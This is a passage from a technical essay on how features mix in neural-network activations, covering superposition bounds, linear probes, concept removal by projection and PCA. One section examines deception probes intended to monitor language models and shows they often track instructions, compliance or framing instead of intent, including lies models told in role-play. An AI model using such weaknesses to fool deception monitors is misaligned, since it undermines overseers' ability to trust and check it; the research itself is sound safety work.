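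For comparison, they use a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. The decoder there knows the feature directions. Many sets of feature values could have produced a given activation, and it picks the set with the smallest sum of absolute values. With suitable directions, it recovers every combination of up to k features exactly in a width of order

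k log(n/k)

For linear readouts with a fixed ε, Garg and colleagues prove that a width of order k² log n is enough and that the width must be at least of order

(k² / log k) log(n/k)

With either sparse recovery or linear readouts, a layer can hold exponentially many features relative to its width, as long as few are active at once. But doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the width that sparse recovery needs and roughly quadruples the width that linear readouts need.

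The proof that k² log n dimensions are enough assigns each feature a random direction and reads the feature by projecting onto that direction. With that many dimensions, all pairs of directions are likely to overlap by less than ε/k. At most k features are active, so their interference adds up to less than ε.

The lower bound is harder, because it has to rule out every choice of directions and readouts. The argument goes roughly as follows:

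1. Write the products v_i · w_j in a table. Its rank is at most d and its diagonal entries are close to 1.
2. A theorem by the mathematician Noga Alon shows that a table with ones on its diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is too small, any group of about n/(4k) features must therefore contain a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.
3. Draw a point for each feature and a line between every interfering pair. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and lines, implies that when every large group contains a line, the network has many lines in total. Some readout must then pick up more than ε/k from each of at least 2k other features.
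4. At least k of those 2k contributions have the same sign. In a text where exactly those k features are active, they push the score off by more than ε.

Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and an activation function to a linear readout does not change the lower bound. An increasing function such as ReLU or the logistic function never reverses the order of two scores, so if a threshold separates the texts with a feature from the texts without it after the function, some threshold already did so before. Garg and colleagues also prove a bound of the same order for features that are either present or absent, so the same limit applies to logistic probes and single neurons in the next layer. The ReLU helped in the one-dimensional example, but this does not contradict the bound, because that decoder still fails when both features are active and the bound covers every combination.

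Suppose there are a million features, with at most 100 active at once. The formula for sparse recovery gives about 920 dimensions, and the lower bound for linear readouts gives about 20,000. Both figures leave out unknown constants, so they compare rates of growth and do not predict the size of any real layer. The constants can be large. With the explicit constants in Garg and colleagues' random construction, an error below 0.5 and a 99 per cent chance of success would take about 2.6 million dimensions, more than one per feature.

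### Typical texts and single features

That figure is so high because the construction has to work even for the worst text, in which all the overlaps push a score the same way. If 100 active features each contribute an overlap of about 1/√d with the same sign, the interference is 100/√d. In most texts the contributions have mixed signs and largely cancel, leaving about 10/√d. With k active features, keeping the interference small requires a width proportional to k² in the worst case, but only to k in most texts.

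Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, makes this precise for random directions and readouts along each feature's own direction. For any one fixed set of k active features, without noise, all n errors stay below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

With a million features, 100 active, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, this comes to about 15,300 dimensions. The construction that needed 2.6 million dimensions used the same kind of directions and readouts. The only difference is that the guarantee now covers any one combination of features, with a small chance of failure, instead of all combinations at once.

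The result assumes that the features' directions are unrelated to which features occur together, which may not be true in trained models. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which could have similar directions because they usually appear together. This overlap helps when each feature's presence is evidence for the other, but it causes errors in a text about Christmas in July.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, find a similar difference when the directions are fixed and the active features are random. They ask when a ReLU readout with a suitable bias identifies exactly which features are active. For evenly spread directions, it succeeds on nearly all random inputs with up to about d/log n active features, but it is guaranteed to succeed on every input only up to about √d. In one of their examples, 50 features share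 25 dimensions and every pair overlaps by 1/7. Their formula guarantees correct answers only for up to three active features, but they also show an input with six that the readout gets right.

A ReLU readout still leaves some error in the values it returns. In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) analysed the small networks introduced by Elhage and colleagues, assuming that all features are independent and equally likely. Without the ReLU, the error falls linearly as the layer width d grows. With it, the unexplained share of the variance drops to k/d, up to constant and logarithmic factors, once d is well above the average number k of active features. They also show that no other function applied separately to each score improves on ReLU by more than a constant factor, because the interference acts like noise and a function of a single score cannot subtract it. Sparse recovery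 can be exact because it solves for all the features together, but it requires their directions as input.

We also can't infer much from the lower bounds about a probe for a single feature. If a layer with 20,000 dimensions stores a million features along random directions, and each feature appears independently in one text in 10,000, about 100 are active at a time. Reading any one feature along its own direction picks up interference with a variance of about 100/20,000 = 0.005. The feature itself has a variance of only 0.0001, so even after the best rescaling its R² is about 0.02. If one feature instead appeared in half of all texts, its variance would be 0.25 and, with the same interference, its R² would be about 0.98. Researchers mostly build probes for concepts that are common in their data, often with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so their probes can be accurate on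 average even in a layer where most features have no clean readout.

Even the rare feature is easy to detect in this case. Its presence raises the score by 1, while the interference has a standard deviation of 0.07, so a threshold at 0.5 would almost never be wrong. The R² is low because the small errors on the 9,999 texts without the feature add up to more than the signal from the one text that has it.

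A low probe score therefore does not prove that a feature is absent. Shi and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the one-dimensional example. The layer may store the feature in a form that only a nonlinear decoder can read, or the researcher may have chosen a measure that penalizes rare features. Information is lost only when texts that differ in the feature produce the same activation. For example, three equally active features 120 degrees apart cancel out, which gives the same activation as when none of them is active. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that if at most two of those three features can be active at once, each combination of values produces a different activation.

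## Labels that track several features at once

The mixing described so far arose in the layer itself, because feature directions overlapped or outnumbered the dimensions. A researcher's choice of examples and labels can also produce a mixed direction, even when every feature has its own orthogonal direction and there is no superposition.

### What the mean difference contains

Each activation is a sum of terms f_j w_j. The average activation over a class is therefore the sum of the features' average values, each times its direction. Subtracting one class average from the other gives

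m = sum over all j of Δ_j w_j

where Δ_j is the average of f_j over examples with the label minus its average over examples without it. Every feature whose average differs between the classes adds its direction to m, in proportion to the difference. The label only sorts examples into two groups, and nothing in the calculation singles out the feature that the researcher had in mind.

Take the running example again, with w_1 = (1, 0) for truth and w_2 = (0.6, 0.8) for formality. Suppose the true statements come from an encyclopedia and the false ones from an internet forum, so that formality rises half as much as truth does between the classes. Then Δ_1 = 1, Δ_2 = 0.5 and

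m = (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.3, 0.4)

Steering with m adds half a unit of formality for every unit of truth, even though the cosine between m and w_1 is 0.96. m is worse as a readout, because it gives the score 1.3 f_1 + 1.1 f_2, or f_1 + 0.85 f_2 after rescaling. The overlap between the truth and formality directions explains only part of the f_2 term, since the score would still be f_1 + 0.5 f_2 if they were orthogonal.

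Correcting for the covariance within each class reduces formality's share of the probe's score, but only if formality varies within the classes. If all true statements are equally formal and all false ones equally informal, the training data cannot show whether the label refers to truth or formality.

### When the concept's own features are enough

We might expect a trained probe to ignore a correlated feature that it does not need. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that it may not. Their lemma covers a case that should favour a clean probe. Split the entries of each activation into a block h_c, which depends on the concept, and a block h_o, which holds other features. With labels y = 1 and y = −1, the probe's score is

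v · h = v_c · h_c + v_o · h_o

and a clean probe has v_o = 0. The lemma makes four assumptions:

- The two blocks share no entries, so the concept's directions are orthogonal to all the others.
- Some clean probe classifies every training example correctly, so the other features cannot improve its accuracy.
- The other features also separate the classes on the clean probe's margin points, which are the training examples closest to its boundary. They need not do so anywhere else.
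- Training leaves the activations fixed and centred on zero, and it finds the probe with the widest margin between its boundary and the nearest examples, as logistic regression without regularization does here.

Under these assumptions, the trained probe always gives some weight to the other features.

The proof starts from the best clean probe and shows that tilting it slightly widens the margin. Scale the clean probe so that y times its score is exactly 1 on the margin points and more than 1 on all other examples. Then choose a unit vector u in the second block that separates the margin points, and form the tilted probe

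v = (α v_c, √(1 − α²) ‖v_c‖ u)

with α slightly below 1. Its length is the same as before, so a higher value of y times the score means a greater distance from the boundary. On a margin point, the concept's contribution falls from 1 to α, while the other features add a positive amount proportional to √(1 − α²). At α = 0.99 the loss is 0.01, and √(1 − α²) is 0.14. As α approaches 1 the loss shrinks faster than the gain, so some small tilt moves every margin point further from the boundary. The remaining examples had room to spare, and a small enough tilt keeps them above 1. The clean probe therefore did not have the widest margin.

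Four training examples are enough to see this. Let the two feature directions be orthogonal, w_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (0, 1), and let the label depend only on the sign of f_1:

| Label | f_1 | f_2 | Distance from the clean boundary | Distance from the widest-margin boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 2 | 1.57 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.12 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.57 |

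The widest-margin probe points along (1, 0.5), so its score is f_1 + 0.5 f_2. Yet f_2 averages zero in both classes, so Δ_2 = 0 and the mean difference lies along w_1. f_2 agrees with the label on the hard examples and disagrees on the easy ones. Checking only its overall correlation with the label would not reveal that it contributes to the probe's score.

Kumar and colleagues also prove a converse for concepts that occupy a single entry. In that case, the widest-margin probe uses the other features only if they separate the margin points.

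### Detecting a concept that is absent

The experiments use four datasets, each with a main task and a concept whose label can correlate with the task's:

| Dataset | Main task | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words such as "nobody" or "never" |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does a tweet mention another user? | The author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Is a tweet positive or negative? | The author's race, inferred from wording and location |
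| Synthetic-Text | Does a sentence contain number words? | The sentence's length |

For the three real datasets, Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model that turns a text into a vector. For the synthetic dataset, they summed word vectors. They varied κ, the share of examples on which the task label and the concept label agree. At κ = 0.5 the two labels are unrelated, and at κ = 1 they always match.

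To test detection, they first trained the network for its main task on examples that all had the same value of the concept, such as sentence pairs without negation words, so that its activations would not contain the concept. They then trained a probe to predict the concept from those activations. At κ = 0.5, the probe's accuracy was about 50 per cent, which correctly indicated that the concept was absent. Accuracy rose with κ on both MultiNLI and the synthetic data, because the probe could predict the concept from the main task's features. In another run, where the activations did contain the concept, accuracy was about 94.5 per cent at κ = 0.5 and still rose with κ.

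This result doesn't depend on the lemma, because when a concept is absent, correlated features are the only way to predict it, and any reasonable training method will use them. We can detect a probe that relies on correlated features by testing it only on examples where the two labels disagree. Kumar and colleagues compare a classifier's accuracy on those examples with that of a classifier trained on data where the unwanted label is constant.

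### What projection removes

Iterative nullspace projection is a common way to remove a concept from a model's activations. Researchers train a linear probe to predict the concept, project out the direction of the probe's weights, and repeat until new probes can no longer predict it. If a probe's weights mix several features, each projection also removes part of the other features.

In the four-example layer, the first probe points along (1, 0.5). After the projection, the second entry of the activation is no longer f_2 but

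0.8 f_2 − 0.4 f_1

An unrelated classifier that read f_2 from this entry now depends on f_1. The activation (1, 0.5) becomes (0, 0), losing both features. But the concept is still partly readable, because (2, −0.5) and (−2, 0.5) land on opposite sides of zero. A second round therefore removes the only remaining direction and sets every activation to zero. Kumar and colleagues prove that the first projection generally damages other features in this way, that later projections cannot repair them, and that enough rounds can destroy all the information in the representation.

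The main-task classifiers in the experiments did not use the concept and were kept frozen, so removing the concept correctly would have left their accuracy unchanged. On the synthetic data, accuracy fell to 50 per cent at every value of κ, and fell faster at higher values. On MultiNLI, it fell to chance at every value except κ = 0.5. On the two Twitter datasets, it fell below 60 per cent when the labels were correlated.

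The usual precaution is to stop when main-task accuracy begins to drop, but by then the classifier can rely on the concept more than it did at the start. At that point, on the synthetic data with κ = 0.8, changing only a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probabilities by about 25 percentage points.

These results also undermine amnesic probing, which removes a concept by projection and treats any loss of accuracy as evidence that the model was using it. Here accuracy fell even though the classifiers had not used the concept. The same problem affects *Caught in the Act* (2025), which trains deception probes on six models and uses iterative projection as one of two checks that the probes are not just capturing correlated features. Some of the directions the procedure removes can come from a correlated feature, so the number of rounds does not show how many directions represent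 deception.

Training a network against a probe, so that the probe can no longer predict the concept, has a similar weakness. If a main-task feature agrees with the concept on 80 per cent of examples, the probe can use that feature to reach 80 per cent accuracy even after the concept is gone. Kumar and colleagues found that the probe's accuracy levelled off near this agreement rate, κ, so the accuracy could not show whether the concept remained. On MultiNLI, the trained classifiers still relied on the concept.

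### Truth and polarity

The best-studied case in language models concerns true statements that contain the word "not". In an early study, Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier of true and false statements on affirmative sentences, and Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that it failed on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this failure with two directions. They approximate the activation at the end of a statement as

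h = μ + t w_G + t p w_P

Here μ is the average for the statement's topic, t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction w_G points towards true statements, whether affirmative or negated. The polarity-sensitive direction w_P points towards true affirmative statements and false negated ones. The product tp is 1 if the statement would be true without any "not", and −1 if it would be false. For example, "Paris is not in Japan" is true, so t = 1, but "Paris is in Japan" is false, so tp = −1.

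In a training set of affirmative statements, p is always 1, and t and tp are identical on every example. The decomposition then gives

m = 2(w_G + w_P)

For negated statements, the difference between the true and false averages is 2(w_G − w_P). Projecting it onto w_G + w_P shows how far apart the probe's scores for true and false negated statements will be:

2(w_G − w_P) · (w_G + w_P) = 2(‖w_G‖² − ‖w_P‖²)

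If the two directions are equally long, true and false negated statements have the same average score, and the probe does no better than chance on them. If w_P is longer, the true ones score lower than the false ones. When each class contains equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, tp averages zero in both classes, so w_P drops out and m = 2w_G.

Bürger and colleagues used least squares to estimate both directions in LLaMA3-8B from statements on six topics, such as city locations and chemical element symbols. On held-out topics, w_G classified both affirmative and negated statements accurately, while the polarity-sensitive direction classified affirmative statements accurately but got almost every negated one wrong. They found the same structure in Gemma-7B and LLaMA2-13B.

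The researchers then built a classifier that uses w_G together with a direction for polarity, and compared it with logistic regression trained on the same balanced data. Both were about 94 per cent accurate on new topics. They also tested both on 49 lies and 55 truthful replies that the model itself gave in role-play scenarios, where the new classifier scored 95 per cent and logistic regression 79. Balancing for polarity was enough when the new statements resembled the training data, but logistic regression had apparently also learned something that did not carry over to the role-play replies. It may have learned features that correlate with truth only within a particular topic. After the researchers projected out both w_G and w_P, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, which suggests that such features exist for that topic.

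In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem replicated the structure in Llama-2-7B. For each city they wrote four statements, combining the right or wrong country with the presence or absence of "not". Their method compares the activations for the four statements without using truth labels. The first direction it returned separated true statements from false ones, the second separated statements by whether the un-negated claim was true, and the third by polarity. They describe the directions as orthogonal, but their method would return orthogonal directions for any model.

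Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suggest that the failure on negated statements depends more on the model than on the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on negations of the same facts. In Llama-2-7B, the probes failed on all six topics. They succeeded on four topics in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in the version of that model trained to follow instructions. Success meant an AUROC above 0.5. (The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

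That threshold is low, because in the two-direction model the average scores have the right order whenever w_G is slightly longer than w_P, and the probe can still be badly mixed. Schouten and Bloem found a general truth direction for city statements in a different layer of Llama-2-7B once they used both polarities, so the failure in that model doesn't show that it lacks one. The trend across models still suggests that general truth accounts for more of the difference between true and false statements in larger models, so a careless choice of training data does less harm there.

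### Exclusive-or features

The exclusive-or of two yes/no features is true when exactly one of them is true. When the features take the values 1 and −1, their product carries the same information, so tp is an exclusive-or of truth and polarity. If a layer only stores the two features along their own directions, a linear probe cannot compute their exclusive-or. The four possible activations form a parallelogram, and the exclusive-or puts opposite corners in the same class, so no straight line separates the classes. A linear probe can recover the exclusive-or only if the model has computed some nonlinear combination of the two features.

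Combining a claim with "not" is obviously useful to a language model, but experiments on LLaMA-2-13B suggested that linear probes can also read combinations with no apparent use. Researchers put "Alice:" in front of half the city statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Probes could tell with near-perfect accuracy whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, and this worked for every pair of features tried. Shuffling the model's weights removed the effect, so it seems to come from training. An attempt with another model reached at most 75 per cent accuracy, which is weak evidence for the effect because a probe for plain "or" is also right in three of the four possible cases.

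If this holds generally, any feature that stays constant in the training data can cause the same problem as polarity. Suppose a researcher wants to probe for feature a, and an unrelated feature b always equals 1 in training. Then a and the product ab are identical on every example, and the difference between the class means is 2(w_a + w_ab). If w_a and w_ab are equally long, the probe drops to chance on texts where b equals −1. The researcher had no reason to suspect b, because a feature that doesn't vary can't correlate with the label.

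Probes often transfer to new kinds of text, although taken literally, this argument implies that they hardly ever should, because some feature nearly always changes. A truth probe trained on the "Alice" statements worked well on the "Bob" ones, though a probe trained on affirmative statements transferred poorly to negated ones. Probes probably transfer as often as they do because most exclusive-or directions are short. In the same experiments, the name and the negation appeared among the first three principal components, and their exclusive-or became visible only from the sixth onwards. If w_ab is orthogonal to w_a and a third as long, the gap between the probe's average scores shrinks by only 20 per cent when b changes.

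Researchers disagree about why these combinations exist. They may be accidental. For example, a model might write "Alice" into its activations slightly differently when "not" is also present, because both compete for the same attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between tokens). A probe could detect the combination from even a small systematic difference. Alternatively, early layers might compute many combinations in advance so that later layers can use the relevant ones. In either case, no layer can make all of them readable. A theorem by the mathematician Jürgen Forster implies that reading every exclusive-or of n features, including those of three or more at once, takes at least 2^(n/2) dimensions. The 5,120 dimensions of LLaMA-2-13B would therefore be enough for at most 24 features.

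### Lie detectors that follow something else

Mixing features matters in practice for deception probes, because developers hope to use them to monitor models. Some of these probes, including one in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), use the difference between mean activations on deceptive and honest texts as their direction. That direction contains every feature that differs on average between the two sets of texts, which may include the instructions, the tone and the character the model is playing.

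Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight linear probes from earlier work, which differed mainly in their training data. Three models each answered nearly 1,500 questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, giving 8,916 answers in total. At first, a probe could succeed by recognizing the character's instructions, because every false answer followed such instructions and no true answer did. When the researchers placed both answers to each question after the same character instructions, many of the probes failed.

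To find out what the probes were tracking, von Klinski and colleagues built three further datasets, each of which set truth against one other concept:

- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model comes to find a false answer more likely than a true one.
- **Persona belief.** The instructions describe a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to say so.
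- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer breaks the rule by using round brackets, and the false answer follows it.

All eight probes failed at least one of these tests. Many of them strongly tracked concepts, such as likelihood or compliance, that correlated with truth in their training data.

The researchers count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a default assistant, even when it fits the character's beliefs. Someone who defines lying by the character's beliefs would judge some of the role-play failures differently. This choice does not affect the compliance test, which involves no character.

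False alarms show the same problem. *Position* (2026) tested existing deception probes on texts that resemble deception but involve no intent to deceive. In these texts, the model gives sarcastic answers, plays a game of "wrong answers only", speaks as an alien or a medieval peasant, or translates someone else's deceptive sentence. The probes often flagged these texts as deceptive, which suggests the probes respond more to a text's framing than to intent.

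Results also depend on how researchers elicit the training examples. Many deception probes learn from a pair of instructions, one asking for honesty and one for deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variance in the probes' performance. A single general-purpose probe improved the AUROC by 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108, though they used the test results to choose. They conclude that the instructions capture deceptive intent rather than particular content, and that deception comes in several kinds that need separate probes. The decomposition also suggests a less favourable explanation, that some of the variance may come from features unrelated to deception, because changing the instructions changes every Δ_j. One benchmark score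 is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

### Whether balanced data solves the problem

There is good evidence that these are faults of the data, which better data should fix. Adding negated statements removed the polarity-sensitive direction from truth probes. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new linear probe on elementary facts and added examples in which the answer conflicts with an instruction. This probe passed all three of their tests and separated true from false answers better than any of the earlier probes. On MultiNLI, repeated projection did no serious harm when the two labels were unrelated.

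Researchers can balance a dataset only for the features they think of. Bürger and colleagues knew to add negations because others had already found the failure. Pairing texts carefully does not avoid this problem. Schouten and Bloem applied their method to a dataset about cause and effect, where the two texts in each pair should differ only in whether the chosen answer is correct. The main direction followed sentiment instead, because one answer often described something pleasant and the other something unpleasant. A second direction predicted the correct answer with 70 per cent accuracy.

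If exclusive-or features matter, the number of combinations to balance grows quickly too. With one unwanted feature b, both b and ab average zero if b is present in half of each class. With two unwanted features b and c, the product abc also has to cancel, so b and c must be unrelated to each other within each class. To cancel every product of q unwanted features, all 2^q combinations must be equally common in each class. Ten features would require 1,024 combinations for true statements and another 1,024 for false ones. Researchers can probably ignore most of these products because their directions are short, but they would have to test that assumption for each probe.

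Equal averages may also not be enough for a trained probe. In the four-example layer, the second feature was perfectly balanced overall but not among the examples nearest the boundary, so the widest-margin probe still used it. The synthetic experiment of Kumar and colleagues is consistent with this, since projection eventually destroyed the main task's features even at κ = 0.5. They suggest adding counterfactual examples, which change the concept and keep the rest of the text the same. These help only to the extent that they cover all the ways the concept appears. For example, extra training data reduced the false alarms of a lie detector for Mistral-7B, but the improvement did not carry over to other domains.

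Even perfect balance corrects only the errors that come from the labels. In the running example, it restores the mean difference to w_1, but a readout along w_1 still includes some formality because w_1 overlaps with the formality direction.

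## Why principal components blend features

PCA uses no labels, so a badly chosen label can't distort its results. But it depends only on the variances and covariances of the activations, and these rarely determine the feature directions.

### What the covariance matrix contains

In the linear picture, subtracting the mean activation replaces each feature's value with its deviation from that feature's average. Multiplying out (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ and averaging over the data then gives

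C = sum over all i and j of cov(f_i, f_j) w_i w_jᵀ

If the features are uncorrelated, only the terms with i = j remain:

C = s_1² w_1 w_1ᵀ + s_2² w_2 w_2ᵀ + … + s_n² w_n w_nᵀ

Here s_j² is the variance of f_j. The variance of the readout along a unit vector v is therefore

vᵀCv = s_1² (v · w_1)² + … + s_n² (v · w_n)²

To find the first principal component, we maximize this sum while keeping the length of v at one. Setting the gradient of vᵀCv − λ(vᵀv − 1) to zero gives Cv = λv. So v is an eigenvector of C, and its eigenvalue λ is the variance along it.

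A direction that overlaps with several features collects variance from all of them, so a direction between two features often beats both. To see when a feature direction can be a component, multiply it by C:

C w_i = s_i² ‖w_i‖² w_i + sum over all j ≠ i of s_j² (w_j · w_i) w_j

If the feature directions are linearly independent, the result is a multiple of w_i only when w_i is orthogonal to every other feature direction that varies in the data.

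PCA on d-dimensional activations returns at most d components, so a layer that stores more than d features cannot have a separate component for each. The components are also mutually orthogonal, so if two feature directions are not orthogonal, at most one of them can be a component.

Tied eigenvalues cause a different problem, which affects orthogonal features too. If two eigenvectors have the same eigenvalue, any combination of them also satisfies Cv = λv, so PCA can return any perpendicular pair of directions in their plane. Near ties cause almost as much trouble in practice. Suppose two uncorrelated features have orthogonal directions of length one and variances of 1.1 and 1. In a sample of 400 examples, their covariance will typically differ from zero by about 0.05 by chance, which is enough to rotate both components 22.5 degrees away from the feature directions.

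PCA ranks components by variance, which is a poor guide to meaning. A feature with value 1 in a share p of texts and 0 in the rest contributes p(1 − p)‖w_j‖² to the total variance. If the feature directions are equally long, a feature found in half of all texts has 250 times the variance of one found in a thousandth of them, even if the rare one has more influence on what the model writes. *Fresh in memory* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on two datasets in sequence. A linear probe could tell from the activations which dataset a text belonged to, but the two groups overlapped completely in a plot of the first two components. The first ten components together explained less than 30 per cent of the variance, and the signal was in directions with even less variance.

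### Two overlapping features

Take the running example, with w_1 = (1, 0) for truth and w_2 = (0.6, 0.8) for formality, and let the two features be uncorrelated with variance 1. The covariance matrix has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Because both directions have length one and their inner product is 0.6,

C(w_1 + w_2) = 1.6 (w_1 + w_2)

C(w_1 − w_2) = 0.4 (w_1 − w_2)

The components are therefore the sum and the difference of the feature directions, scaled to length one:

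| Component | Direction | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0.894, 0.447) | 1.6 | 0.894 (f_1 + f_2) |
| Second | (0.447, −0.894) | 0.4 | 0.447 (f_1 − f_2) |

Both components mix truth and formality. The first explains 80 per cent of the variance and measures truth plus formality, so steering along it adds the same amount of each. More data would not help PCA separate them. A layer that stored two orthogonal features along (0.894, 0.447) and (0.447, −0.894), with variances of 1.6 and 0.4, would have exactly the same covariance matrix, so PCA would return the same components for both layers.

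The first component moves towards w_1 if truth varies more than formality:

| Variance of f_1 divided by variance of f_2 | Angle between first component and w_1 | Score, scaled to respond to f_1 at full strength | f_2 added per unit of f_1 when steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27° | f_1 + 1.00 f_2 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 7° | f_1 + 0.70 f_2 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 3° | f_1 + 0.64 f_2 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.3° | f_1 + 0.60 f_2 | 0.01 |

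When truth dominates, the first component becomes a good steering vector for truth, but it never becomes a clean readout, which would have to point along (1, −0.75). The second component approaches (0, 1), which is orthogonal to w_1, so projecting onto it measures formality without interference from truth. But (0, 1) equals 1.25 w_2 − 0.75 w_1, so steering with it adds formality and removes truth.

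### Three features in a plane

With three features in two dimensions, PCA may find nothing at all. Let the directions have length one and lie 120 degrees apart:

w_1 = (1, 0), w_2 = (−0.5, 0.866) and w_3 = (−0.5, −0.866)

If the features are uncorrelated and all have variance s², the squares of the first entries add up to 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, and so do the squares of the second entries. The cross terms cancel. Hence

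C = 1.5 s² I

The variance is the same in every direction, so sampling noise determines where the two axes PCA returns from a finite sample point, and a new sample would give different ones.

This can also happen in larger layers. The lower bound on total squared overlap derived earlier is reached exactly when all d eigenvalues are equal. So for uncorrelated features with equal variances and unit-length directions, an arrangement minimizes total squared overlap exactly when the activations have the same variance in every direction, which leaves PCA no basis for choosing one axis over another.

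The features may still be easy to find by other means. If their values are never negative and usually only one is active, most activations lie on three rays from the origin, which are easy to see in a plot. The covariance matrix does not capture this pattern, which sparse methods depend on.

A component can also match a feature by coincidence. In the less symmetric arrangement from the section on linear readouts, w_2 was (0.6, 0.8) and w_3 was (−0.6, 0.8). With equal variances, C then has 1.72 and 1.28 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first component is (1, 0), which is w_1, and the second is (0, 1), which lies halfway between w_2 and w_3. The activations alone give no reason to trust the first component more than the second.

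### Correlated features that collapse together

In the examples so far, each feature had its own direction in the layer, and PCA blended them. A network can also blend features when it forms the activation, and then no later analysis can separate them.

Researchers study this with autoencoders, small networks trained to compress n feature values into d numbers and then reconstruct the originals. A linear autoencoder does this best by performing PCA on the feature values. As Prieto and colleagues explain, it keeps the top d principal components of the features' covariance and discards the rest.

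Suppose a network has two dimensions to represent four features, each with variance 1. The features form two pairs, with a correlation of 0.8 within each pair and none between pairs. Within a pair, the normalized sum has variance 1.8 and the normalized difference has variance 0.2. The network keeps the two sums, which loses only 10 per cent of the total variance. But both features in a pair then have the same direction (w_1 = w_2), so a text with only feature 1 produces the same activation as a text with only feature 2.

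Elhage and colleagues included pairs of correlated features in their toy models. Prieto and colleagues note that PCA maps the features in each pair to indistinguishable points in that set-up, because every principal component carries significant variance and a narrow layer has to discard some of them.

Whether a nonlinear network behaves like PCA depends partly on how sparse the features are. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with a ReLU to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense (often active), the network stored the two most important ones in orthogonal directions and dropped the other three, much as PCA might. When each feature was zero 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

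Correlations and layer width also affect how a network arranges features. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on 12 features whose correlations followed a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the network with a ReLU learned the same arrangement as PCA. Between six and ten, it arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with 12 it gave every feature its own orthogonal direction. They also explain that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours PCA-like solutions because their squared weights add up to d, the number of dimensions, while storing each feature at full strength and filtering out interference with a ReLU needs a total of about n, the number of features.

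If a trained model has merged two features in this way, a direction that responds to both matches what the layer stores. A researcher who calls that direction a mixture is using a finer set of features than the model has.

### A few very large coordinates

In language models, the first component often has little to do with the content of the text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the middle layers of ten models and found that the first component accounted for 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance. The cause is massive activations, which are enormous values in a few entries of the activation at a few tokens. Early layers write these values to create attention sinks, which are tokens that attract attention from the rest of the text largely regardless of their meaning.

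Extreme values in one token out of a hundred can dominate PCA. Suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions, each with an ordinary variance of 1, and one token in a hundred has an extra 1,000 in one particular entry. This adds 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000² = 9,900 to that entry's variance, more than twice the ordinary variance of all 4,096 dimensions combined. The first component then points almost exactly along that entry and explains 71 per cent of the variance. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports even larger entries, of around 8,000, in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

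The large values often sit at the first token, so it is natural to leave that token out. Delisle and Tan recomputed the first component's share of the variance with different tokens excluded, using texts of up to 128 tokens. Special tokens here are markers, such as one for the start of a text, that the software adds:

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
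|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |

Leaving out one token stops the first component from dominating the variance in GPT-2 and Llama but barely changes Qwen. Even in Llama, when the researchers left out the start-of-text marker, the first component still held 91 per cent of the variance after they dropped the first position. The choice of tokens may also explain why *Model Internal Sleuthing* appears to conflict with these results. It places Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the Llama model tested here, among the models that need hundreds of components to explain most of their variance.

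The first principal component's large share of the variance comes from training. In untrained copies of Pythia-160M, that share never exceeded about 5 per cent. In the trained model, it rose from 5 per cent at the input to 93 per cent a few layers later, then fell to 6 per cent after the final normalization. Centring the activations does not stop the first component from aligning with their mean. In Pythia-1.4B, the first component of the centred activations had an absolute cosine of 0.95 with the subtracted mean.

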